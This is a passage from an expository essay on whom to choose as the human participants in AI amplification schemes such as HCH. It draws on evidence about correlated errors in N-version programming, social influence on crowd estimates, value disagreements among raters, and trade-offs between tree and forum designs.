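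Thompson concludes that the theorem is useless for hiring, since no employer can take on fifty copies of one applicant. Human-based amplification, however, would do more or less that with the best applicant. But the theorem also assumes that each copy starts from the whole problem as the previous copy left it, which, as Thompson notes, rules out any intelligent division of the work. This assumption fits amplification badly, because copies in a tree receive different parts of the problem and different notes. The theorem is therefore relevant to the errors that Hugh makes in every role, but much less so to those that a change of role would fix.

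Thompson also criticizes the simulation, in which the theorem's premises mostly fail. She argues that it shows only that adding randomness can improve a search, which computer scientists have long known. To test this, she assembled groups with the highest possible diversity, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

This objection is strong only if Hong and Page's measure of diversity is a good one. The measure counts how many of the three places in two solvers' lists hold different numbers. Two of her ten best solvers, (10, 6, 17) and (17, 10, 6), therefore differ as much as any two solvers can, yet they try the same three steps in the same repeating order and get stuck at the same positions. A group can have the highest possible score while using only ten step lengths. Her test shows that the measure is poor, but it doesn't show that differences between the solvers were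 irrelevant.

Later work has narrowed the claim. In a 2021 presentation, Page says that the solvers must have diverse heuristics and perspectives and that the problem must be hard, because the ablest person will find the answer to an easy one. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* (2023) adds that random groups are more diverse than groups of experts when the search has many places to get stuck and many possible methods. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022) replicates Hong and Page's models and finds that they cannot show when diversity beats ability, though diversity may sometimes do so.

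Evidence from other kinds of task also suggests that the better choice depends on the work. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012), earlier research found that diversity matters more than ability for estimating quantities, while ability tends to matter more for difficult technical and mathematical problems. So a developer might reasonably use copies of one excellent mathematician for the lemmas in a proof and a mixed group for the transit plan.

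### Programs that failed together

Hong and Page's theorem assumes that somebody can always improve on a solution where the others are stuck. Software engineers have tested a similar assumption with real people. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The method depends on different teams making different mistakes. The Airbus A310 used a simple form of it, in which two separately written programs controlled the flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed.

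In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and all 27 then ran on the same million test cases.

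Six of the programs never failed, and each of the other 21 was right on more than 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from both universities had the shared faults, so the faults did not come from one university or one teacher. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the study had them too. Knight and Leveson also rule out an unclear specification as the cause, because they had already cleaned it up after an earlier experiment. One shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The programmer can check the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if the other two lie on the same side of it and 180 degrees if they lie on opposite sides.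 More than one programmer forgot the second case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong result when a computer rounds.

About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may be harder for everyone, and the programmers' own lists of the difficult parts were surprisingly similar. Another possibility is that compilers and tests had already caught most of the one-off slips, leaving common misconceptions as a larger share of the remaining faults. The same would happen in a large amplification group that checks and votes a great deal. As the group gets better at removing chance errors, shared errors make up more of its remaining mistakes, and agreement among its members becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right.

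*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and the original specification. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, when 115 would be expected if failures were independent. The most common fault was again geometric. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

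Voting was still worthwhile. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three, and 68% of all possible groups of three never failed. One very bad program had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total for all 48, but the other two members of any group outvoted it. Another 18 programs had between 100 and 1,000 failures each, mostly from the shared geometric fault. Nearly all the groups that failed included two of these 18, and they typically failed on the same 419 tests.

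A broader study found that mixing AI models helps only partly. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models, most of them small or no longer current, write programs for 224 contest problems. A majority vote among five programs from a mix of models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when all five came from the same model. Giving the same model different instructions made almost no difference. Failures were even more strongly correlated on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem permits.

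Although mixed groups gained more from voting, groups of five programs from a single model were right more often overall, on 94% of problems compared with 91% for mixed groups. This is probably because the strongest models wrote more of the programs that passed the initial screening, so more of the single-model groups came from them. Similarly, in the four guesses, copies of the best person beat the mixture.

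These experiments resemble amplification in that the students were different people and their task was small and well defined, like those in a tree. But none of the students read anyone else's program. A student who had remembered the 180-degree case could have pointed it out in one sentence, and the others would probably have accepted it without a vote. The figures therefore measure how alike different students' mistakes are, not how many of those mistakes the students could have corrected together.

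### People who rely on the same source

Different people can also make the same mistake because they read the same thing. If five people estimate how many passengers a tram line will carry, and all start from one consultant's forecast, their agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is right.

Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum (2018) calculate how strong such agreement is as evidence in *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning*. In their example, a bag is filled from one of two urns. Five sixths of the balls in the red urn are red, and five sixths of those in the blue urn are blue. Three people each say that the bag came from the red urn. You then draw a blue ball yourself and have to judge which urn the bag came from.

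Before anyone draws, the two urns are equally likely. Each red ball multiplies the odds in favour of the red urn by five, and each blue ball divides them by five. If three people saw separate red balls and each named the urn their own ball pointed to, those balls and one blue ball give odds of 5 × 5 × 5 ÷ 5 = 25 to 1, or a probability of about 96% for the red urn. If all three saw the same red ball, the odds are 5 ÷ 5 = 1, and you have no reason to favour either urn. If the three draw separate balls but hear one another's answers in turn, the third may simply follow the first two, and the probability falls to about 83%.

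Whalen and colleagues gave versions of this puzzle to people online and found that they took shared sources into account. In the first two experiments, participants gave less weight to three informants who had all seen the same ball, but they may not have adjusted enough for informants who had heard one another. In a third experiment, designed to make the predicted difference larger, participants adjusted for informants hearing one another as well.

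This is encouraging, but the experimenters told the participants exactly where the informants had got their information. In an amplification tree, answers often arrive without their sources. The person at the top sees three branches agree on the passenger numbers and has no way of knowing that all three used the same forecast. If every answer had to name its sources, that person could count forecasts instead of answers. Copies of Hugh would benefit too, and probably more, since they would all tend to look things up in the same places.

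### Errors that nearly everyone makes

When most people make a mistake, someone may still know better. Only four of the 27 students compared cosines, and a specialist in numerical analysis would probably have warned all four. A group can remove this kind of error by including the specialist, provided it listens to reasons and doesn't decide by vote. A few other errors affect nearly everyone, and changing the group's members does little to prevent them.

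Some shared mistakes come from how people perceive and estimate. Most visitors misjudged the casino container in the same direction, for example. Others come from how people reason through cases. Knight and Leveson expected people to make the same mistakes at the boundaries of a problem even when they work alone, and the forgotten 180-degree angle is an example. A person who has seen a particular trap before can watch for it, but in an unfamiliar problem nobody may have that experience.

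An ambiguous question can mislead a whole group too. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, some programs failed because the specification left open which of two equivalent angles to compare with a limit, and rounding made the choice matter. Participants in amplification write most of the questions themselves. If one of them asks which routes are "badly served", meaning routes with infrequent trams, every reader may take it to mean crowded routes, and more varied readers will not necessarily notice the misunderstanding.

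The evidence may also be wrong or insufficient. *Jury Theorems* points out that all the available evidence together can fail to determine the right answer, in which case even an unlimited number of ideal voters will sometimes be wrong. But when people disagree about values, there may be no fact for the group to get wrong.

Knight and Leveson compare the problem with hardware design, where engineers look for ways all the designs could fail at once and change the designs accordingly, rather than trusting separate designs to fail separately. For human-based amplification, the equivalent would be measuring the container instead of guessing, having a program check the boundary cases, or asking whoever posed the question what they meant. None of these depends much on who is in the group. If the city's only passenger survey left out everyone who had given up on public transport, any group will underestimate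 the demand until somebody carries out a new survey.

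## Which people to choose

A new survey can show how many people would travel by tram, but not whether lifts at every station are worth more than faster journeys for commuters. Some participant has to make that judgement, and the scheme by Christiano and colleagues has no outside standard to check it against. The choice of participants therefore affects how prudently the group behaves, for instance whether it recommends a plan that nobody has checked, and whose values its answers express, as well as what it can work out.

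A capable person may lack prudence or good values. For example, a brilliant engineer may be reckless, and a careful one may care only about commuters. Developers who choose participants by test scores alone will get a capable group, but they won't have selected for prudence or values.

### Averaging facts and averaging values

Suppose a commuter guesses that a station lift costs €1.8 million, a wheelchair user guesses €1.0 million, and the true cost is €1.3 million. The average of their guesses, €1.4 million, is closer than either one because one was too high and the other too low. A manufacturer's quote would make the guesses unnecessary.

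Now the two have to divide a budget. She would spend all of it on lifts and he would spend all of it on faster trams, so their average is half on each. There is no true share to compare that 50% with, so the difference between their views is not error, and the identity that subtracts spread from error does not apply. The compromise may also serve her badly, because if half the budget pays for lifts at half the stations, only about a quarter of all possible journeys will have a lift at both ends.

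Voting has a similar problem. Add lower fares as an option, and suppose the group splits into three equal camps:

| Camp | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Lifts | Faster trams | Lower fares |
| Speed | Faster trams | Lower fares | Lifts |
| Cost | Lower fares | Lifts | Faster trams |

Two thirds of the group prefer lifts to faster trams, two thirds prefer faster trams to lower fares, and two thirds prefer lower fares to lifts. Whichever option the group picks, two thirds of its members prefer another one. Adding more members in the same proportions would not change this.

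Real disagreements usually mix facts with values. The commuter might change his mind when he learns how many elderly people avoid stations with stairs. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to tell disagreements about values from disagreements about facts when writing an AI constitution, a set of principles that developers train a model to follow. It proposes marking a provision as contested only if the disagreement survives informed discussion, comes from a whole section of society and not just individuals, and concerns values rather than facts that evidence could settle. The constitution would then keep the minority's wording beside the majority's.

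An amplification group could do something similar by returning one design for a city that prioritizes access and another for one that prioritizes speed. Whoever asked the question would still have to choose, but would know that the choice was between access and speed.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, expect some disagreements about good and bad to persist even if everyone had unlimited time and knowledge. They suggest that an AI system that detects such a disagreement can choose an action reasonable on either view, or wait while people deliberate further. They describe waiting as hopefully safe, though perhaps not the best choice. In the transit case, even waiting favours one side, because the wheelchair user can't reach the platforms until there are lifts.

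### The case for one person

If every participant is a copy of Hugh, everyone in the tree applies the same values. In a mixed tree, people in one branch may treat step-free access as a requirement while those in another weigh it against speed, and the person at the top may not notice. The answer can also depend on who is assigned to each position. If 60% of the participants favour speed, 40% favour access, and the person at the top decides, developers who assign positions at random will get the access plan in 40% of runs.

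Stubborn people also gain influence in a mixed group. Suppose two participants take turns revising a draft budget. One wants to spend 50% on lifts, but she is flexible and moves the draft only a tenth of the way towards her figure each turn. The other wants to spend 100% and moves it nine tenths of the way. After a few rounds the draft alternates between about 95% and 99%, although the average of their opinions is 75%.

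Copies of Hugh also have the advantage of using words in the same way, so they should misunderstand one another less often than a mixed group would. Even occasional misunderstandings add up. If a question passes down through ten people, each with a 95% chance of understanding it as the sender meant it, its meaning survives only about 60% of the time. A copy who lacks the context can still misread a question. Definitions and worked examples would help a mixed group, though someone would have to write them.

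Developers can also test a single person much more thoroughly. To be 95% confident that Hugh fails on fewer than 1% of questions of a given kind, they need to see him answer about 300 of them without failing. Reaching the same confidence about each of 1,000 people would take 300,000 answers. This difference matters most for dangerous failures, which are rare and so take many tests to rule out.

However, the tests only cover conditions like those in which Hugh took them. A person who has always been honest while living on a salary might behave differently with a trillion dollars, even if his values stay the same, because he could do things he never could before. Hugh at the head of an enormous tree is in a similar position. Also, nobody the developers could choose will agree with them about everything, let alone with everyone the system will affect.

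### Good members and bad groups

Copies of one person should also have few conflicts of interest. Economists trace much of the waste in firms and markets to people who want different things and therefore hide or distort what they know. Critics of HCH doubt that shared goals would remove most of this waste. They point to companies of about twenty people who largely want the same thing and still struggle to coordinate.

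One reason is that people often can't tell how much work a request will create for whoever has to carry it out. Copies of Hugh would have this problem too, since the copy at the top has not seen the work below. But in theory HCH can add copies easily, so it could assign far more of them to coordination than a company could afford to hire. Nobody has tested whether this would be enough.

Hubinger thinks the safety of HCH depends on the specific people in it and the policy they follow. He hopes that developers can instruct them well enough to rule out "memetic selection", in which the ideas that spread best prevail whether or not they are true. He accepts that people in the tree might follow a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose. One reader replied that human society is also made up of humans, yet often does things that no intelligent person would decide to do.

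This could happen even with copies of a prudent person. Suppose Hugh always adds 10% to a cost estimate for safety. If an estimate passes through seven levels of copies, it almost doubles, although no copy decided to double it. The city then abandons a tram line it could have afforded. The remedy is a better policy, such as letting only the copy at the top add a margin, and choosing a more careful person could make the problem worse.

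Strict instructions reduce such risks but also limit what the group can do. A group that answers only arithmetic questions is very safe but can't plan a tram line, so a claim that HCH is safe means little without a description of what HCH can do.

Developers could go further and write a detailed manual for splitting questions, which Hugh would follow. His wisdom would then matter much less, although he could still notice a misprint in a question and answer it sensibly. But the choice of who writes the manual would now matter, because the tree would inherit the writers' blind spots and values. The writers would also have to foresee many of the problems that Hugh's judgement was supposed to deal with.

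### The case for several people

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists ways groups outperform individuals. People with different skills can produce things that none of them could produce alone, and learning from somebody who knows a task often takes less effort than working it out. Copies of Hugh can read the same manuals as anyone else, but none of them can ask a colleague who has spent twenty years running a tram network.

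Hubinger raises a related worry that some hard problems may need flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce by splitting questions. If so, a group of different people might include someone who has the insight, while a thousand copies of one person, all approaching the problem the same way, might never have it.

A group also protects the developers against choosing badly. Suppose one in twenty of the people who pass their interviews is reckless. If the developers copy a single person, there is a 5% chance that every participant in the tree will be reckless. If they instead choose three people and give each a veto over the final plan, a reckless plan gets through only if all three are reckless, and the chance of that is about 0.01%.

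The vetoes would also block some good plans. If a careful person wrongly rejects one good plan in ten, three such people with vetoes will block about 27% of good plans. Under majority rule they would block only about 3%, but reckless people would then have a 0.7% chance of holding the majority. All these figures assume that the three interviews fail independently, but an interviewer who mistakes confidence for good judgement may well do so in all three.

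The argument from values is harder to quantify. If one person's judgement is used throughout the tree, that person has more influence over its answers than any mayor has over a city. A participant who writes a free-text list of badly served riders has to decide who is worth mentioning, and thousands of such decisions shape the final comparison. Some defenders of amplification reply that each participant makes few value judgements because most of the work consists of small, well-defined tasks, but this is true of looking up a construction cost and not of writing such a list. Several people would at least have a chance to notice that their lists differed.

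### Looking for good judges

All these arguments depend on how much people differ and on whether developers can detect the differences. Irving and Askell argued in 2019 that AI safety needed social scientists for this reason. They wrote mainly about debate between AI systems, but expected some of what researchers learn about the human judges to apply to amplification too.

Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier of the judge. It makes judges more reliable if they give up a bias when somebody points it out, and less reliable if they welcome arguments that support it. If this is right, debate may work only when the judge's ability is above some threshold. Irving and Askell call the threshold an intuition, and add that it might differ so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many. The same would probably hold for Hugh, whose errors on his hard questions become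 more certain when copies of him vote.

Irving and Askell hope that researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges", much as the Good Judgment Project did with "superforecasters". In that project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and who stayed accurate for years. They improved with practice and by working in teams. Ordinary forecasters were also still more accurate one or two years after brief training in probability.

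But forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, while amplification is meant for questions that nobody can yet answer reliably. Irving and Askell therefore propose starting with questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. They stress that nobody knows whether a person who judges well in one subject will do so in another. If the ability doesn't carry over, a candidate's excellent test results in engineering will be weak evidence of how they would judge a dispute over housing.

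For some questions of value, developers can test a person's consistency without knowing the right answer. Irving and Askell cite an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to American employers. Otherwise identical résumés got different response rates depending on whether the name sounded White or African American. An outsider can know that the name should not decide whom an employer hires without knowing who should get the job. Developers could test Hugh the same way, by asking him about one bus route twice and changing only the name of the neighbourhood.

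A judge may also fail because of the debate's format. In one of Irving and Askell's informal debates, experts argued about theoretical computer science, and a layperson sided with the one who was lying. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never realised it. Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout the next debate, which fixed the problem. A single case proves little, but a developer who had replaced the judge with a cleverer one might never have found the cause.

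### What happens when the raters change

The best direct evidence that the choice of participants matters comes from people rating finished answers, as in approval-based training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

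Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. The statistical model behind these figures uses odds, so the percentages are probably differences in the odds of a higher rating, which are smaller than they sound.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate versions of seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups:

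| Ratings used for training | Compared with | Quality measured | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Conservative | Emotional awareness | 5.0 points |
| White | Black | Emotional awareness | 4.7 points |
| Female | Male | Toxicity | 3.4 points |

These differences are real but modest, and the word "advantage" should be used carefully, because any score for emotional awareness depends on someone's idea of what it is. The topic may also have enlarged the differences, since men and women have more reason to disagree about responses on gender than about responses on transport costs.

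People within each group disagreed a lot too. Raters from the same group scored between 0.33 and 0.44 for agreement on toxicity, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. So a developer who chose one liberal, or one woman, would learn only a little about what other liberals or women think. This is evidence against copying a single representative of each group, even if the developers pick the groups fairly.

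Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on the majority's rating for each response. This is evidence for keeping disagreement in the data, but part of the gain may come from having more data. The 1,761 responses had 5,475 toxicity ratings, so taking a majority vote leaves about a third as many ratings to learn from.

Developers have also asked the public directly. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four possible responses to each one. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. The participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned the limits of acceptable speech, such as political or sexual content and criticism of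 conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is limited evidence that it makes little difference whether the company or the public writes the rules, because OpenAI chose the prompts, every participant had to read English, and the ranking model had learned from earlier human preferences. The remaining 20% also included contentious subjects, where the choice of participants matters most.

OpenAI used the public's input as evidence about people's values, but decided for itself which of the proposed changes to make. It adopted some, deferred others, and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. It focused on preferences that participants shared, left their disagreements for later research, and did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

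*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) gave the public a larger role. Its researchers, several of them at the AI company Anthropic, collected principles from members of the public and trained a language model on them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes this model as performing as well as or better than one trained on the company's own principles, and sees this as a step towards more democratic AI. Developers apparently don't have to give up performance to let more people contribute. This doesn't settle whose values the model should have, because a model trained on one set of principles applies them to every user, including those who voted against them.

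Most research still only measures such mismatches. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) observes that few papers try to make a model's answers reflect the spread of values in a population. None of these projects tested amplification. Their participants judged complete answers and did not split questions or rely on one another's work, so the choice of people could matter more or less in an amplification tree than it did in these projects.

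### Rules for choosing

Experts are the natural choice for technical subquestions, where ability tends to matter more than variety. But knowing a subject and judging arguments about it are different skills. For example, an experienced tram engineer may be the best person to estimate the cost of a lift but a poor judge of whether the city should build it. Irving and Askell note that expertise reduces bias in some fields, but that experts in political forecasting may do worse than non-experts.

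A representative sample has a better claim to speak for the city on whether to build the lift, but it has to be large. If one resident in fifty uses a wheelchair, a random panel of ten has an 82% chance of including no wheelchair user, and even a panel of 100 has a 13% chance. Developers can reserve places for small groups, but they must then decide which groups matter, and a reserved place helps little if the panel simply votes. A representative sample also has only average skill at spotting a bad argument.

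Developers who want to reduce shared errors could choose people for the differences between their mistakes. Suppose five candidates take a test of ten yes-or-no questions:

| Candidate | Questions answered wrongly | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 8 |
| B | 1, 2 | 8 |
| C | 1, 3 | 8 |
| D | 4, 5, 6 | 7 |
| E | 7, 8, 9 | 7 |

Candidates A, B and C have the three highest scores, and their majority vote gets 8 of the 10 questions right. The majority vote of A, D and E gets all 10 right, because no two of them fail on the same question.

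The pattern may be luck. Twenty candidates can form 1,140 groups of three, and some of those will look perfectly matched on any short test, so developers would have to test the chosen group again on new questions. They also can't assume that people from different backgrounds will make different mistakes, since students at two universities made the same mistakes in Knight and Leveson's missile programs. Because the method needs questions with known answers, it can't directly show how people will fail on the questions developers built the group to answer.

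Choosing people for caution raises a different difficulty, because caution is partly a matter of values. Developers could identify people who know when to stop by leaving a crucial fact out of some test questions and seeing who points out the gap. But a participant who rejects every plan with a construction risk is accepting the accidents that the city's old buses will keep causing. A group made up entirely of such people may be as one-sided as a group of enthusiasts.

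It may be enough for most of the people who make the final decisions to be trustworthy. Beltoft and colleagues simulated a process in which citizens contribute to an AI constitution and a committee deliberates on it. The constitution remained stable when half of the citizens had bad intentions, as long as people with good intentions held 75% of the committee seats. This suggests screening the people who decide more strictly than the people who contribute. But the 75% was an assumption of the simulation, and developers don't yet know how to find such people.

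Developers could combine the rules by giving people different jobs. Specialists could answer the technical subquestions, people who have made different errors in the past could check the answers, and a representative panel could decide how to weigh access against speed. Beltoft and colleagues warn that whoever designs such a procedure already makes value judgements that no public process has authorised.

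A tree also makes the jobs hard to combine. The wheelchair user may be near the bottom of the tree, where she answers one subquestion about platforms and sends her answer up. If the person above her leaves it out of the summary, she won't find out, so she can't object.

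## A forum in place of a tree of questions

The way the tree connects people prevents the wheelchair user from objecting, however carefully its members are chosen. On a forum, where participants read, answer and rate one another's posts, she could see how her answer was used and object. But she could also see everyone else's views before forming her own, and experiments on human groups show that this can undo much of the benefit of having different people.

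### What each participant sees

Ought, a research organisation that tested Christiano's ideas on people, compared several arrangements in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Each worker has 15 minutes and sees one workspace, which holds a question, the subquestions asked so far and their answers. In a plain tree, a worker who has to multiply 351 by 5019 might ask others for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, then add the results to get 1,761,669. The worker who calculates 300 × 5019 never learns what the product is for.

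Follow-up questions and pointers make the tree less rigid. With a follow-up question, a worker can ask for more from somebody who has already answered. Ought's version allows several different follow-ups from the same point in a conversation. Nobody can reset a real person's memory, so a new worker would read the earlier exchange and continue from there. A pointer is a label that stands for some data, such as a book or a list of a million numbers. Workers can pass the label on without reading the data, or open it and look at a part. This lets a tree handle material that no worker could read in 15 minutes.

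In a relay, one worker after another improves the same document. Ought writes a relay of three workers as

H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

where x is the question and the number is how many turns remain. The innermost worker goes first and starts from an empty answer, and each later worker starts from the previous one's notes. One participant in an online discussion of HCH imagined a relay of a million turns, in which each copy studies the best thoughts so far on a problem and spends the rest of its time improving them. The copies would need long enough turns to learn what their predecessors had found out.

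Ought also describes workspaces that stay open after somebody answers the question. Anyone who receives one can improve the answer, and the system then marks as out of date every workspace that relied on the old answer. Of Ought's arrangements, this is the closest to a forum, but each worker still sees only one workspace at a time, and a program chooses which.

| Arrangement | What a participant sees | Who can correct an answer |
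|---|---|---|
| Plain tree | One question and the answers to their own subquestions | The person who asked |
| Tree with follow-ups and pointers | The same, plus any material they can open | The person who asked, after further questions |
| Relay | The question and the latest version of one document | Whoever comes next |
| Forum | Any thread, with its replies and votes | Anyone who reads the thread |

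Ought prefers the narrower views because a worker in a tree has a clear job, which is to be as helpful as possible to whoever asked the question. If a worker's edits could directly change distant parts of the work, it would be less clear what a good worker should do. This difficulty arises throughout a forum. Someone who replies to a post about lifts is also writing for the people planning the budget, who may want something different.

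### A proposal without a design

The suggestion that HCH could use a forum comes from the same online discussion as the relay of a million turns. One participant had complained that HCH is a psychological monoculture that passes messages through tiny bottlenecks. Someone replied that HCH could contain several people. An AI system could learn to imitate the whole group at once, or the people could communicate through a fixed interface, such as posts on a forum. The person who replied imagined putting the entire AI safety community on the forum, but not the entire world, because harmful AI-written material would probably get in.

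Nobody seems to have developed this idea further. Developers would have to decide who can start a thread, which posts each participant sees, what votes do, and who writes the final answer. They can borrow parts of the design from Ought, and most of the evidence about the rest comes from experiments on estimates, ratings and simulated scientists.

### One mistake in the tree and on the forum

Suppose a plan for the new transit system puts a lift in each of its 20 stations, and the group has to say which riders the plan serves badly. In a tree, the person at the top passes this question down. Somebody further down asks which stations lack a lift, is told "none", and concludes that riders who cannot climb stairs can make every journey.

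The mistake is to assume that every lift is working. If each lift is out of service 5% of the time, and a journey with one change uses four lifts, all four will be working only about 81% of the time, so almost one journey in five will fail. The wheelchair user would notice this immediately, but she is in another branch, where somebody has asked her what the lifts will cost to maintain. She answers €400,000 a year and adds that they will break down often. The person who asked needs only the figure and passes on only that. At the top, the two answers are that the plan serves everybody and that the lifts will cost €400,000 a year to maintain, and nothing suggests that they are related.

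Follow-up questions would help if the person at the top suspected a problem and asked her about it. A pointer to the full plan would let her see that each platform depends on a single lift, but her answer would still go to somebody who had asked about money. If her warning has to pass through five summaries, and each writer has a 70% chance of keeping it, it reaches the top about 17% of the time.

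In a relay, she could correct the claim only if her turn came after somebody had written it, and the next person could then delete her correction without her knowing.

On the forum, she opens the thread on badly served riders and explains why the claim is wrong. A maintenance engineer replies with fault records showing that most breakdowns involve one model of lift, so her 5% is too high for the new stations. Someone else suggests a second lift at the station where most people change. Other people can improve her remark on the forum, and she can see whether they have understood her, whereas in the tree it would at best have reached the top unchanged.

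This works only if she opens the thread. If the forum produces 10,000 posts a day and she reads 50 at random, she has a 0.5% chance of seeing any particular post. If twenty people with her experience did the same, the chance that at least one of them saw it would still be less than 10%. A forum therefore needs a way to send posts about access to people who know about access, and whoever sets that up has to foresee which posts these are. A relevant post called "Interchange layout" might never reach her, because its title doesn't mention access.

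Reading a forum also takes a lot of time. In a tree of 1,000 people, each answer needs only one reader, the person who asked for it. If each of 1,000 people on a forum writes one post and reads all the others, together they read about a million posts, which would take more than 16,000 hours at a minute each. Participation may also be very uneven. On Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) measured inequality of participation at 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 on similar parts of Reddit.

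A forum saves the group from repeating work, since it needs only one thread for a lemma that a tree might prove in thousands of branches. Ought suggests a similar approach for trees, storing each answer and reusing it whenever the same question comes up. Reusing answers loses nothing with ideal copies, since every copy would have given the same answer, but with different people it loses the second opinions that were the reason for including them. A mixed group should therefore reuse an answer only after several people have looked at it.

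### Can short turns replace long thought?

Both trees and relays work only if many short pieces of work can replace one long one. Ought tested this with relay programming, in which programmers took turns of about ten minutes on a problem and left code and notes for the next person. Programmers working this way had trouble with problems that a good programmer could have solved alone, and critics of amplification see this as a bad sign.

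The result is weaker evidence about trees, because in a relay nobody has to split the problem into parts, and much of the effort goes into understanding somebody else's unfinished work. If reading the notes takes four minutes and writing new ones takes two, a ten-minute turn leaves four minutes for the problem. The programmers may have failed because their turns were too short, even if the problem was easy to divide.

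Critics also make a general argument against splitting problems up. They accept that some work divides well, such as work on assembly lines or in markets with many interchangeable products. But amplification has to keep splitting each part of a problem into smaller parts, and a single part that nobody can split may ruin the answer. If a problem has 50 essential parts and each independently has a 98% chance of being divisible, the chance that all of them are is 36%.

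A group can always do what one person can do by leaving the work to one member, but this gives up the idea that nobody needs to do a large piece of it. Defenders of HCH hope that a long chain of people thinking briefly will be about as good as one person thinking for a long time, but they admit that nobody knows whether it will. Mathematics may be their best case, because a lemma can be stated exactly, and someone who knows nothing of the larger proof can work on it.

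A forum of hired people doesn't depend on whether every task can be divided into small parts. One participant can spend a month on a part that can't be divided, returning to the same thread every day and asking for help when she needs it. But she would be harder to replace with an AI imitation than someone who answers questions in 15 minutes, because developers would need examples of how she works over a whole month. They could record thousands of 15-minute answers in the time it takes to record one such example.

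A forum would still have the coordination problem that critics see in HCH, because its members often wouldn't know how much a request burdens somebody else. During the pandemic, one shared household spent hours each week negotiating what its members could do. It then let them do as they liked if they estimated their risk and paid the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. The arguments mostly stopped. The members had trusted one another all along, but they had lacked a quick way to tell one another how much an outing would burden the rest.

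In Ought's trees, each worker gets a limited budget of calls to other workers and decides how much of it to allot to each subquestion. A forum has no such limit unless developers add one. Anyone can write "somebody should check all the fault records", and the person who does it may lose a week. Extra coordinators might help, but critics answer that the group would still have to work out how to organise everyone, and that this may be as hard as the original problem.

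### What happens when people see other answers first

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich about geography and crime statistics, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students worked in groups of 12, estimated each answer five times, and were paid for accuracy. Between estimates, some groups learned nothing about the other members' estimates, some saw the average, and some saw every estimate.

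When students could see other answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the groups did not become reliably more accurate. Sometimes the true value ended up at the edge of the group's range or outside it, where someone consulting the group would be unlikely to look.

A group's squared error is the average individual squared error minus the spread, so if the spread shrinks and the group's error stays the same, the average individual squared error falls by as much as the spread does. In the earlier example, the guesses were 90, 95, 120 and 135, and the true value was 100. If everybody moves halfway to the average of 110, the average individual squared error falls from 437.5 to about 184, but the average guess is still 110. A reader who sees guesses between 100 and 122.5 will trust that average more than before, even though they have no better reason to.

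Votes have a similar effect. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment on a real news site where users could vote comments up or down. Over five months, the researchers randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments a single up or down vote as soon as they appeared. The first person to see a comment with the extra up vote was 32% more likely to vote it up than the first person to see an untouched one. The comments given an up vote ended up with ratings about 25% higher on average.

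An extra negative vote did no lasting damage, because later readers tended to vote the comment back up. So readers don't simply copy one another, since they corrected unfairly low scores but not unfairly high ones. The effect of a positive vote also depended on the topic, and was clear in discussions of politics and business, for example, but not economics.

These comments had no right answers, so the experiment measured popularity, not accuracy. But an amplification forum would probably use votes to decide which posts people read first. If a confident but wrong post about lifts happens to get the first vote, it will tend to stay above the wheelchair user's reply. Her reply may suffer from not getting a lucky early vote, though an early vote against it wouldn't do much harm.

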